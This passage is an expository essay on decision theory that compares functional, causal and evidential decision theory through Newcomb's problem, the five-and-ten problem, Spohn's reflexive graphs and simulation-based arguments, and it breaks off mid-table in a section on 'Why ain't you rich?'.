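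In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz finds it puzzling that Yudkowsky and Soares take an FDT agent to be certain that it follows FDT, and hold this fixed in every supposition, without giving a reason. The reason may be that the agent needs some link between the variable it sets and the act it will perform, and certainty that it follows FDT provides one.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion, Fiona doesn't know whether she likes smoking. If she has the lesion, she runs a procedure with a smoker's utilities, and if not, one with a non-smoker's. Suppose she has the lesion, but her credence that she has it is only p. Her program sets the variable for the smoker's procedure. Changing that procedure's output to "smoke" changes what she does only if she has the lesion, and doesn't change whether she has it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to someone who likes it, so its expected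 value is $1,000p higher than that of not smoking, and she smokes. Her program refers to the right procedure even though she doesn't know which of the two it is.

The graph must also separate the procedure from everything else that influences the act. Levinstein and Soares consider a version of the assassin's problem in which 20% of people have a lesion that makes them bolder but also makes them miss. Missing has a utility of −30 and hitting the target has a utility of 10. The graph should have no arrow from the lesion to the procedure, because a lesion can't change what a mathematical function returns. It can only change which function a person runs, or whether she does as it recommends. Some people in this version shoot or hold fire automatically, and FDT controls the others. Of those others, 20% have the lesion, so shooting has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and FDT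 recommends it. In Joyce's model, a CDT agent takes its growing inclination to shoot as a sign of the lesion. This FDT agent doesn't, because the lesion has no influence on what FDT recommends. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that other ways of filling in the story could lead to different advice.

### Another visit to Damascus

The meeting with Death led the CDT agent through a series of revisions that ended in indecision, but Levinstein and Soares think FDT deals with it in one step. In their version, Death is a perfect predictor, survival is worth $1,000, and travelling from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1. The FDT agent reasons that Death will be in whichever city its own procedure selects, so it will die either way, and it stays in Damascus to save the dollar. A CDT agent that follows Joyce's procedure ends up 50.05% confident that it will stay, and may rationally pay the dollar and go.

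In another case, from Ahmed, both cities are free to visit and someone offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether the agent will buy the coin but not how it will land. FDT values buying the coin at 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499 and going to either city without it at nothing. A CDT agent with even credences about where Death will be values each city at $500, so it doesn't buy the coin, although it knows that Death will find it.

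Levinstein and Soares accept that some version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a case meant to be a problem for every standard version. The agent can now also climb Mount Olympus, which is expensive, but anyone who dies there gets to talk with the gods.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
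| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Death will be wherever the agent goes, so an FDT agent expects 0 from either city and 500 from Olympus, and chooses Olympus. An EDT agent does the same. For CDT, each city dominates Olympus, because either city is better wherever Death is.

Levinstein and Soares think the right answer is more obvious here than in Newcomb's problem, and many readers may agree. But a committed two-boxer can refuse to climb for the same reason they take both of Newcomb's boxes. They already accept that a dominated act can be the wrong choice even when it is a sign of a better outcome.

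### The five-and-ten problem

Instead of using a graph, an agent might try to prove from its own source code what would happen if it took each option. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong.

A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own code and the rules of the game. It spends a long time looking for a proof of the following statement, S:

If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

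The program takes the $5 if it finds a proof of S, and the $10 otherwise. This looks safe because S looks false. But suppose there were a proof of S that the program could find.

1. The program would find the proof and take the $5.
2. It would get $5, so the first half of S would be true.
3. It wouldn't take the $10, so the second half would be true as well, because in logic a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.

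So if S is provable, S is true. The program can prove this too, because it follows from the program's code. By a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a standard formal system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S. A proof of S therefore exists, and with enough time the program finds it and takes the $5.

S is true, and every step of the proof is valid. The program's mistake is to treat "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" as information about what would happen if it took the $10. The statement is true only because the program never takes the $10.

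Knowing that one chooses well can cause similar trouble. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rational agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If she learned that she had taken the $1, she might conclude that she had a good reason, such as a man nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. If she reasoned like this while comparing her options, she would overvalue the $1 bill because she knows she is rational.

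An FDT agent avoids both mistakes by setting its output to "take the $10" and following the arrow to the amount it receives, which is $10. It doesn't ask why it would have made that choice. But it can do this only if its graph has the right arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet knows how to work out arrows of FDT's special kind from evidence, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. (One repair for agents that use proofs is to have them take any option that they prove they won't take. A consistent agent built this way can never find such a proof.)

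### Supposing that a function returns something else

Fiona's procedure returns "one box". When she supposes that it returns "two boxes", she supposes something as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 having a different sum. Schwarz doubts that she can usefully do this.

In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime number, and derive a contradiction. But anything follows from a contradiction. If Fiona reasoned this way from the supposition that her procedure returned "two boxes", she could conclude both that the closed box would be empty and that it would contain a million dollars.

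Fiona might refuse to draw some of these conclusions. But then her credences under the supposition would no longer obey the laws of probability, because she would be certain of the rules of arithmetic and of something that contradicts them. Schwarz adds that the supposition is about a function in general, not one event, so it must also settle whether FDT would return the same answers in other problems if it returned a different answer in this one. If its other answers would change too, Fiona might choose an act here because of the benefits of another act in a different problem.

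Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. This is a good reply as long as Fiona doesn't know what her procedure returns. It is weaker once she has worked it out, because mathematicians don't usually ask what else would be different if a theorem they have just proved were false.

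A better reply appeals to the graph. Fiona changes one variable and follows the arrows instead of deriving logical consequences from her supposition, so the contradiction doesn't spread. But her conclusions then depend entirely on which arrows the graph has, and Schwarz could ask whether any arrow should lead to her procedure's outputs in other problems.

A defender of FDT can repeat Topper's point that every decision theory requires agents to imagine acts they won't perform. But a CDT agent only has to imagine a particular event going differently, and Schwarz thinks philosophers understand suppositions of that kind fairly well.

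He suggests that an FDT agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes two boxes here". This may be false, but it isn't impossible. It would work in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor studied this particular agent. It seems less useful in the twins' game, because if the agent had been a different kind of agent, its twin might have stayed the same, whereas changing the function they share changes both.

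Changing every instance of the function has strange results too. Schwarz imagines someone deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a miserable life is worth 10 to him, a happy one 100, and never existing 0. If FDT recommends children, he exists and is miserable, which is worth 10. If it recommends against them, he has, say, only a 5% chance of existing and being happy, which is worth 5. So FDT recommends having children, even though he already exists and can't change that.

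A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that if FDT agents always got the same answer, the father would also have needed an FDT father with the same problem, and so on without end, so nobody could be in this situation. Schwarz answered that he had meant the correlation to be imperfect. The case is then possible, and an FDT agent does worse in it than a CDT agent would.

### When are two procedures the same?

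In a 2019 LessWrong critique of FDT, MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the calculators run different algorithms. If people in the foreign country use it to mark positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. Nothing inside the foreign calculator determines which interpretation is correct, yet FDT's advice could depend on it.

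An agent can arguably ignore a difference in notation between its own code and its twin's. If it can prove that its twin's code is a translation of its own, it knows that their choices will match, just as someone who understands the signs used by two calculators can work out one's answer from the other's.

But a mere correlation also lets us infer one thing from another, and FDT is supposed to ignore mere correlations. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only for the gene. An agent's choice is then evidence about the forecast, even though the predictor hasn't modelled anyone's reasoning. If such evidence were enough to justify an arrow, FDT would give the same advice as EDT here.

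FDT needs a relation that is stricter than correlation but looser than identical code. Levinstein and Soares concede that there is no full theory of it yet. Their examples treat reliable predictions differently. They hold that Death's location depends on the agent's procedure as long as his predictions are reliable, even if he just looks them up in a book. But a predictor who goes by eye colour is 99% reliable about blue-eyed people, and they say that her forecast doesn't depend on the procedure. The difference must lie in *why* a prediction is reliable, and they leave that for later work.

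FDT looks simpler as a search through programs. Write the environment as a program that takes a policy as input and returns a payoff. For the twins' game, this program runs the policy once to get the agent's move, runs it again to get the twin's, and looks up the payoff. It returns 2 for the policy "always cooperate" and 1 for "always defect", so the search selects "always cooperate". Each candidate is a different program with its own output, so the search doesn't require imagining that a function returns something it doesn't. In this picture, a CDT agent assumes that it can overwrite the policy's answer after the predictor has run the policy. That assumption would be fair if an unforeseeable cosmic ray might flip the agent's choice at the last moment, but not if the choice comes from the same policy that the predictor ran.

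This is a clear account of what a programmer should do before installing the same policy in two machines, but it is less clear what it means for an agent in the middle of the game. The predictor ran the agent's actual procedure, which is the search itself, rather than any of the candidate policies. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar variant of FDT, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used some other function to decide. They conclude that this doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the agent would still have to imagine that everyone who predicted its actual function had predicted the candidate's output instead. Someone also has to decide which lines of the environment run the agent's policy, which is easy when the other player is an exact copy but not when it is the agent's brother.

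### People without source code

Wei Dai's list of open problems for UDT includes how people should reason about which other agents will make the same choice they do. UDT treats this as a mathematical problem, which it assumes an agent can work on because it has its own source code. People have no such code to read.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people already manage this to some extent, since they often notice when someone is predicting them and think about how their choices relate to what others expect. In Newcomb's problem, a rough idea is enough, because taking one box is better if the agent is even 0.1% confident that the predictor modelled its procedure.

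An agent needs to know more in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a person has credence r that a stranger runs the same procedure as she does, and the stranger's choice otherwise has nothing to do with hers. Cooperating is better by 1 if they share a procedure, and defecting is better by 1 if they don't, so she should cooperate only if r is above one half. But she can't see the stranger's reasoning, she sees only part of her own, and nobody has told her how similar the two must be to count as the same. FDT gives her a threshold but little help in working out whether her credence should be above it.

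### Acts and dispositions

Fiona uses her observation, x, to identify which of her procedure's outputs to consider, because x is part of the name of the variable she sets. She doesn't simply rule out the possibilities that conflict with x. This matters when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes. Fiona compares two policies for when she sees it. If she would take only the full box, she expects about $990,000. If she would take both, she expects about $11,000, because she would then probably find the second box empty. So she takes only the million, even though she can also see the $1,000.

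In an example from MacAskill's 2019 critique, an agent must take one of two boxes. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. The right box is empty and costs $100. A predictor put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one, and she errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying the bomb is there. According to FDT, the agent should still take the left box. An agent with that policy almost never encounters a bomb, so even if it values its life at a billion dollars, the policy costs it far less than a cent on average, compared with about $100 for a policy of taking the right box.

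Schwarz makes the same complaint about someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT can recommend refusing, because people known to refuse rarely receive threats. Schwarz replies that avoiding blackmail "isn't on the table" because the person is already being blackmailed.

Some defenders answer that the agent can't be sure it is in the real situation. If the predictor made her forecast by simulating the agent, the agent looking at the bomb might be the simulation, and its taking the left box would keep the bomb out of the real left box. A critic can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows it is real. But if the agent acts on that knowledge and the simulation can't, the simulation may no longer predict the agent well. A selfish simulation might also see no reason to burn to benefit the real agent. This reply supports FDT's advice but not its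 formula, because a CDT agent that thought it might be the simulation could also have a reason to take the left box.

A more general criticism is that a decision theory should assess acts, not dispositions. A disposition to take the left box may be useful, and a programmer might want to build a machine that has it, but it doesn't follow that taking the left box is rational when there is a bomb in it. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT tells an agent which act to perform, not which algorithm to have. So FDT assesses acts, but by what would follow if the agent's procedure returned them. The critic is right that this needs an argument, since a disposition's usefulness isn't automatically a reason for each act it produces.

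Yudkowsky and Soares offer several arguments, including that the correct theory should endorse its own use, but they rely most on how much utility FDT agents get. They consider a blackmailer who can do $1,000,000 of damage, demands $1,000, and threatens only people she expects to pay. If 0.09% of the time she wrongly expects a person who would refuse to pay up, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. Fiona, an FDT agent, would therefore refuse even after receiving the threat, but she would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%.

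Their averages include people who never receive a letter. Schwarz counts only the people who receive one, and among them, those who pay lose much less. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist won't agree that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the closed box.

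Schwarz also doubts that a builder who wanted cooperative machines would need FDT. Suppose a CDT agent in the twins' game cares about its twin's payoff as much as its own. If the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2 = 4 to the agent and defecting is worth 3 + 0 = 3. If the twin defects, cooperating is worth 0 + 3 = 3 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. Cooperating now dominates, and the agent can work this out without knowing that its twin thinks as it does. The agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thinks it would almost never face that choice in a world like ours.

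## Would a CDT agent that models itself take one box?

An FDT agent wins the million by asking what would follow from its decision procedure's output, but nobody yet has a full theory of how to answer that question. Ordinary causal reasoning would be a simpler way to win it. Facts about how the agent makes decisions are among the causes of the predictor's forecast, and perhaps a CDT agent takes both boxes only because it leaves itself out of its causal model.

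### A variable for the agent's rule

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, represent the agent in a causal graph by pairing each variable with a second one, its *mechanism*, which determines how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the rule to the act, and a separate path runs from the rule to the prediction. The act and the prediction together determine the payoff.

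CDT, EDT and FDT can all use this graph, but they calculate different quantities from it:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

D is the act, D̃ is the rule, Obs is what the agent has observed, and "do" is Pearl's operation for setting a variable. EDT treats the act as evidence about the prediction. CDT cuts the arrow into the act, so the act no longer counts as evidence about the prediction. FDT sets the rule, which changes both the act and the prediction.

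A CDT agent with a complete model of its own rule still takes both boxes. CDT's formula doesn't mention D̃, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that a CDT agent can use a graph that includes D̃ but doesn't need one.

FDT's formula also leaves out the agent's observations, and its arrows stand for logical dependence as well as physical causation. To separate these changes, MacDermott and colleagues consider theories that make only some of them. *Updateless CDT* sets the rule and leaves out observations, but its arrows stand only for physical causation.

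| | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twins' game |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless CDT agent defects against a twin because the two players' rules are separate physical things with a common cause, the source code that both machines compiled. Changing the rule on one machine doesn't change it on the other. An FDT agent instead considers what would happen if the code compiled differently on every machine.

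Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem without appealing to logical dependence, but an agent already facing the boxes can't set the rule it had when the predictor examined it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest randomised trials for estimating each theory's values. Suppose an experimenter waits until the boxes are ready and then tosses a coin to decide how many each person takes. If the predictor couldn't foresee the tosses, the people who take two boxes get $1,000 more on average. Now suppose the experimenter instead gives people a rule at random before the predictor examines them. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, those with the one-box rule get $979,000 more on average. Both trials measure causal effects, but someone already facing the boxes can only choose how many to take, which is what the first trial varies.

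Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks the second kind of question about whole theories. His model has a variable for the theory an agent follows, and an arrow from it to the prediction, because a predictor might pick up on effects of the theory such as eye movements or neural activity. He imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, through education for instance. Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and Δ (delta) the amount by which the probability of a two-box forecast would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT agents to take one box, the CDT population does better on average by

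x − zΔ

CDT therefore does better if Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 for the usual prizes. CDT is better by $1,000 if the theory has no effect on the forecast, and EDT is better by $999,000 if the theory completely determines it.

A CDT agent in this model compares only acts and doesn't make the policy-maker's comparison. It takes both boxes whatever it believes about its decision theory, even though that theory is one of the causes of its act and may also be a cause of the prediction.

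Sjölander also proposes a "personal decision theory", under which each agent does what it expects, based on its own model, to be best for itself. He contrasts this with CDT, which he defines by an act's average effect in a population. If smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for 40%, his CDT agents all smoke, while his personal decision theorists smoke only if it is good for them. Lewis might not have seen this as a rival to CDT, since his formula uses the agent's own credences, including any about what sort of person it is. Personal decision theory also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

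### Spohn's reflexive graphs

Wolfgang Spohn was a committed two-boxer for decades, and his earlier work denied that agents have credences about their own acts. He accepted the usual explanation that two-boxers end up poorer because the predictor rewards irrationality, but it later began to sound self-pitying to him. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.

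He starts with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. By noon the scan will be over, so you will have no reason to drink. If you know that now, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink.

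Spohn thinks the usual way of drawing such problems treats making a decision and carrying it out as one thing. He adds a separate node for the decision, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention, and calls the result a *reflexive decision graph*. If you decide before midnight, your decision affects both the scanner's reading tonight and what you do tomorrow. Suppose you would pay $500 to avoid the sickness. Deciding to drink is then worth $10,000 − $500 = $9,500, and deciding not to drink is worth nothing. So you should decide to drink, and at noon you should pick up the glass without thinking any more about it, because Spohn counts refusing to reconsider as part of being decided.

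He draws Newcomb's problem the same way, with arrows from the decision to both the act and the prediction, and none running backwards in time. So if the predictor reads the decision reliably, deciding to take one box is worth far more than deciding to take two.

Ellery Eells, a proponent of the tickle defence, had already drawn a graph with a node for the decision. In his graph, some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the decision, so the tickle defence applies, and an agent that knows its own decision situation should take both boxes. Spohn instead makes the decision itself the common cause.

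Spohn illustrates the difference with two smoking cases. In the first, a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, so a person with the desire may as well smoke. In the second, the desire causes cancer by some route other than smoking. Spohn says that a rational person who knew this would not have the desire, and so would not smoke. He considers himself a causal decision theorist because of how he treats the correlation between smoking and cancer. He ignores it in the first case, as CDT does, and counts it in the second only because the decision behind the act is a cause of the harm.

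### The act and its cause

In Spohn's graph of Newcomb's problem, the decision causes both the act and the prediction, but the act doesn't cause the prediction. To get a recommendation about the act, he replaces the decision node with an arrow from the act to the prediction. This "shadow arrow", as he calls it, indicates that the two had a common cause.

CDT's recommendation depends on the direction of the arrow. When Spohn removes a common cause from an ordinary causal graph, he draws the new arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. Here, that arrow would run from the prediction to the act. CDT cuts every arrow that leads into an act, so the connection would disappear and CDT would recommend taking two boxes. Spohn therefore adopts a special rule for decisions, under which the arrow always starts at the act. He justifies this rule by arguing that it shouldn't matter whether a side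 effect of a decision comes before or after the act.

He is right that the timing shouldn't matter, but cutting the arrow in both cases would also treat them alike. Suppose that deciding to ask for a raise makes a man blush. Whether he blushes just before or just after he speaks, the decision caused the blush, not the words. The blush should therefore count when evaluating the decision to ask, but not when evaluating the act of asking. Spohn's rule gives the right answer only if the agent is evaluating its decision.

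A causal decision theorist can do that, because making a decision is an event with effects of its own. This helps Spohn with the toxin puzzle, where you hear the offer in time to decide before midnight. But in Newcomb's problem, people usually learn about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. Spohn replies that you may have been committed to taking one box all along, by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals this commitment. He compares it to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you probably held for years without considering the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

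Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that people can reconsider a view and come to a quite different conclusion. Spohn replies that, from the agent's own point of view, foreseeing a second decision about the same act means admitting that the first wasn't really a decision. But this only moves the difficulty to whether the agent can still choose. Suppose an agent discovers that it has always been committed to one box, and so becomes 99% sure that the closed box is full. If it can still take both, doing so would gain it $1,000. If it can't, it is finding out what it will do, and advice can't change that.

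The agent's self-knowledge causes a further problem for Spohn's reflexive model, which assumes that the agent knows which decision situation it is in. In his graph, as in Eells's, that knowledge screens off the act from the prediction. An agent that kept the knowledge in its calculation would therefore take both boxes, as an EDT agent does once it knows its own strategy.

Spohn gets a different result because he takes this self-knowledge out of the model, along with everything that follows from it, before the agent calculates. He says it has no effect on which act is best, which lets him keep a version of his old principle that credences about one's own acts play no part in choosing. His agent also believes that it is rational and will stay so. It can use that belief to predict what it will do, but not as a premise in working out which act is best.

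An agent could avoid the question of what it can set by reasoning only about what its choice implies. If it believes that it and its twin run on identical computers, it can infer "if I cooperate, both computers cooperate" and "if I defect, both defect", and so it cooperates. The same reasoning leads it to take one box. The agent needs to know what it runs on, but it doesn't need to know the name of its decision theory. However, it no longer distinguishes what its act causes from what its act is a sign of, so it makes the same choices here as an EDT agent.

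### The simulation argument

A different proposal keeps CDT's rule but changes what the agent believes about where it is. The LessWrong post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a reliable predictor almost certainly works by simulating people, because you could defeat the predictor by basing your choice on any process in your head that it couldn't simulate. But a good enough simulation of you would have the same thoughts as you and would believe it was standing in front of two real boxes. So you can't tell whether you are the original or the copy.

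Suppose the predictor runs one copy and fills the closed box if the copy takes one box. The agent has a credence of 1/2 that it is the copy. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000 for the original. If it is the original, taking one box forgoes $1,000. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the resulting advantage of one box:

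0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

More generally, if s is the agent's credence that it is the copy, taking one box is better when 1,000,000s > 1,000(1 − s), which is true when s is above 1/1,001.

Some readers of the post objected that CDT can't allow a choice to affect an earlier prediction. The post's author replied that every effect comes after its cause. The predictor scans the original, the copy chooses, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and then the original chooses. In Lewis's terms, the agent gives some credence to a dependency hypothesis on which its act determines what goes into the box, and an agent with that credence is following CDT when it takes one box. Another commenter compared the agent to someone who knows she is descended from a famous person, but not whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild. She can still reason causally without knowing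 which she is.

The calculation assumes that the copy cares about the original's money, even though the copy will never spend any of it and may cease to exist once it has chosen. The post acknowledges that this assumption might be wrong, but adds that a designer would probably want to build agents this way. Suppose the copy gives the original's money a weight of w compared with its own, and expects nothing for itself. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original, taking one box is better when 0.5 × 1,000,000w > 0.5 × 1,000, or w > 0.001. An almost entirely selfish copy would therefore still take one box. If it were completely selfish, only the chance of being the original would count, and taking two boxes would be better by $500.

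Omar would now take one box, even though he still calculates as CDT directs and still thinks he follows EDT. He doesn't need to predict his counterpart's choice, because whatever that choice is, taking one box adds $1,000,000 if he is the copy and costs $1,000 if he is the original. His belief that he might be a copy is about his location, and he could hold it without any opinion about decision theory.

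Neal accepts the argument where it applies, but thinks it applies only to nearly perfect predictors. EDT and CDT give different recommendations as soon as the predictor's accuracy is slightly better than chance, and he describes in detail how someone could achieve that today, using statistical patterns in people's histories and in the results of an examination. Nobody simulates anyone's thoughts in these cases, so he recommends taking both boxes. He argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that anything with the right functional organisation is conscious, the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it was a simulation. CDT then recommends taking one box. Neal thinks that CDT is right in both kinds of case, and that the problem has remained unsettled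 for 57 years because philosophers haven't said concretely how the predictor works.

Neal's two-boxers have to be very sure that nobody has simulated them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the predictor ran a copy of the agent and filled the box according to the copy's choice, and that otherwise she used statistics. On average, there are 0.01 copies for every original. If the agent divides its credence in that proportion, it is about 0.99% confident that it is the copy, which is almost ten times the threshold for taking one box. Neal's realistic cases avoid this problem because the participants know that the technology to simulate them doesn't exist.

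### How to count copies

Dividing credence in proportion to the number of copies is controversial. Cooper and colleagues show why with a predictor who is only 75% accurate. She tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she fills the closed box or leaves it empty at random. If it lands tails, she runs a copy of the agent and bases her decision on the copy's choice. This case has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, remembers no earlier waking, and has to say how likely heads is. Some philosophers, using a method called *halfing*, answer 1/2 because she always knew that she would wake at least once. Others, using *thirding*, answer 1/3 because on average only one in three wakings follows heads. Halfing gives the agent in front of the boxes a credence of 1/4 that it is a copy, while thirding gives it 1/3.

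With the usual prizes, both methods favour one box. Suppose instead that the large prize is only $2,500. Before the problem begins, the agent would want to be someone who takes one box, because taking one box is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875 on average, while taking both is worth 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625.

| Method | Credence that it is a copy | Advantage of taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/4 | 0.25 × $2,500 − 0.75 × $1,000 = −$125 |
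| Thirding | 1/3 | 0.333 × $2,500 − 0.667 × $1,000 = $167 |

Only thirding leads CDT to the policy that is best *ex ante*, meaning as judged before the agent finds itself in the problem. In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved more generally that CDT combined with a generalised form of thirding always permits the *ex ante* best policy if the only correlations come from exact copies of the agent.

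CDT may also permit other policies. Neal argues that if the simulations are unreliable, so that the predictor runs several, the agent may do best by choosing at random. A simpler case with reliable copies shows how this can happen. Suppose the predictor runs three copies, each makes its own random choice, and she fills the closed box if at least two of them take one box. If all the others are certain to take one box, no single copy can change the majority. The agent could then only gain by taking both boxes, since it might be the original, so a policy of always taking one box gives the agent a reason to abandon it.

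Let x be the probability with which the agent and its copies each take one box. The agent has a credence of 3/4 that it is a copy, and if it is, its choice decides the majority with probability 2x(1 − x), when the other two copies disagree. Taking one box and taking both are equally good when

0.75 × 2x(1 − x) × $1,000,000 = 0.25 × $1,000

which gives x(1 − x) = 1/6,000. This has two solutions, and always taking both boxes is stable as well.

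| Policy | Expected payoff to the original |
|---|---|
| Always take both boxes | $1,000.00 |
| Take one box about once in 6,000 times | $999.92 |
| Take one box except about once in 6,000 times | $1,000,000.08 |

The last policy is the best ex ante, by eight cents over always taking one box. But CDT permits all three, including the second, which is the worst. An agent that is sure it always takes both boxes will calculate that its vote can't matter, and take both. So self-prediction becomes important again when there are three copies, though the agent could do without it when there was one. Knowing that it follows CDT would not help the agent predict its choice, because all three policies are consistent with CDT.

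### From copies to other correlations

Many correlations don't seem to involve copies of the agent. For example, a twin has her own mind, and a predictor may use a formula. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent could still choose well by treating these correlations as if they involved copies. They describe each correlated part of the world by a *dependence function*, which takes the agent's policy as input and returns the probability of each action that part of the world might take.

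Some dependence functions exactly match what a set of simulations would produce. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice without remembering the first time. As Dorothea's tendency to cooperate rises, Theodora's changes just as it would if Theodora ran three copies of Dorothea for each choice and sided with the majority five times out of six. Dorothea therefore assigns a credence of 6/7 to being one of the six copies and 1/7 to being the real Dorothea. CDT then permits her to cooperate about 88% of the time, which is the best policy ex ante. As with the boxes, it also permits the worst policy, cooperating about 36% of the time.

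For other functions, the agent only needs beliefs that capture how the rest of the world would respond to a *small* change in its policy. Cooper and colleagues call their rule for forming these beliefs "Generalised Generalised Thirding". They prove that it works whenever the dependence function is differentiable, meaning roughly that its graph is smooth. CDT with these beliefs permits a policy exactly when no slight shift towards any act would raise the policy's ex ante value, so it always permits the best policy.

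The method can fail if the dependence function jumps, as it does when a predictor fills the box only for agents with no chance of taking both. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with some kind of jump, no reasonable beliefs about where the agent is will lead CDT to permit the best policy. They count beliefs as reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise. They also show that the results require each copy's random choices to be independent of the others'.

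All of this is arguably CDT. The agent asks what its act would cause in each place it might be. Unlike an FDT agent, it never supposes that one choice settles both the prediction and the original's act. Its credences don't depend on its utilities, so it isn't just believing whatever would make one-boxing look good.

But the credences are strange. If a predictor runs copies of the agent, its credence that it is one of them depends on a fact about the world, but the agent acts as though it might be part of her prediction even when she only uses a formula. Cooper and colleagues suggest that anything certain to act exactly as the agent does should perhaps count as a copy of it. They also note that the same dependence function fits infinitely many sets of beliefs, because one can always add a simulation that the predictor ignores. These sets all permit the same policies but differ in how likely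 they make it that the agent is a simulation. A causal decision theorist who thinks credences should follow the evidence has little reason to adopt any of them if she knows that the predictor has only looked up her age and education.

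## Should a CDT agent wish that it followed another theory?

A causal decision theorist who is sure that nobody has simulated her takes both of Newcomb's boxes and usually leaves with $1,000. People who take only one box usually leave with $1,000,000, so she may well wish she were more like them. If she could also change her decision theory, she would have a practical reason to think about which one she follows.

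### "Why ain't you rich?"

One-boxers and two-boxers can both work out in advance that one-boxers will be richer on average. Gibbard and Harper imagined someone asking a two-boxer, "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" They answered that if a good predictor richly rewards people she expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer named Chloe tells a one-boxer that comparing their winnings isn't fair, because the one-boxer had more money in front of her.

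In James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), a one-boxer, Irene, asks a two-boxer, Rachel, whether she wishes she were the type who leaves the $1,000. Rachel admits that she does, because people of that type are offered a full box. But she still thinks that anyone should take the extra $1,000, whether the other box is full or empty.

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds the standard reply unsatisfying. The reply shows that causal decision theorists are consistent, but an evidentialist will say that an act that predictably comes with a large enough reward is the rational one.

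*Why Ain'cha Rich?* (Lewis 1981) argues that a predictor could not play the same trick on evidentialists, because the story would contradict itself. Suppose a predictor announces that she will leave a million for anyone she expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standards, and that the irrational choice is to take an empty envelope instead of one containing $10. Once the agent believes the announcement, taking the empty envelope is a sign that the million is there, so EDT recommends taking it. The choice is then no longer irrational by EDT's standards, and the predictor has no reason to reward it.

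This argument works only if the agent's choice is still evidence about the reward. If both boxes are transparent, EDT agents take both and usually get $1,000, while people who would take only the full box usually get the million. Meacham also describes a case from Frank Arntzenius in which EDT agents do worse than CDT agents. In it, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox, and before each bet an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet.

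| | Agent wins the bet | Agent loses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
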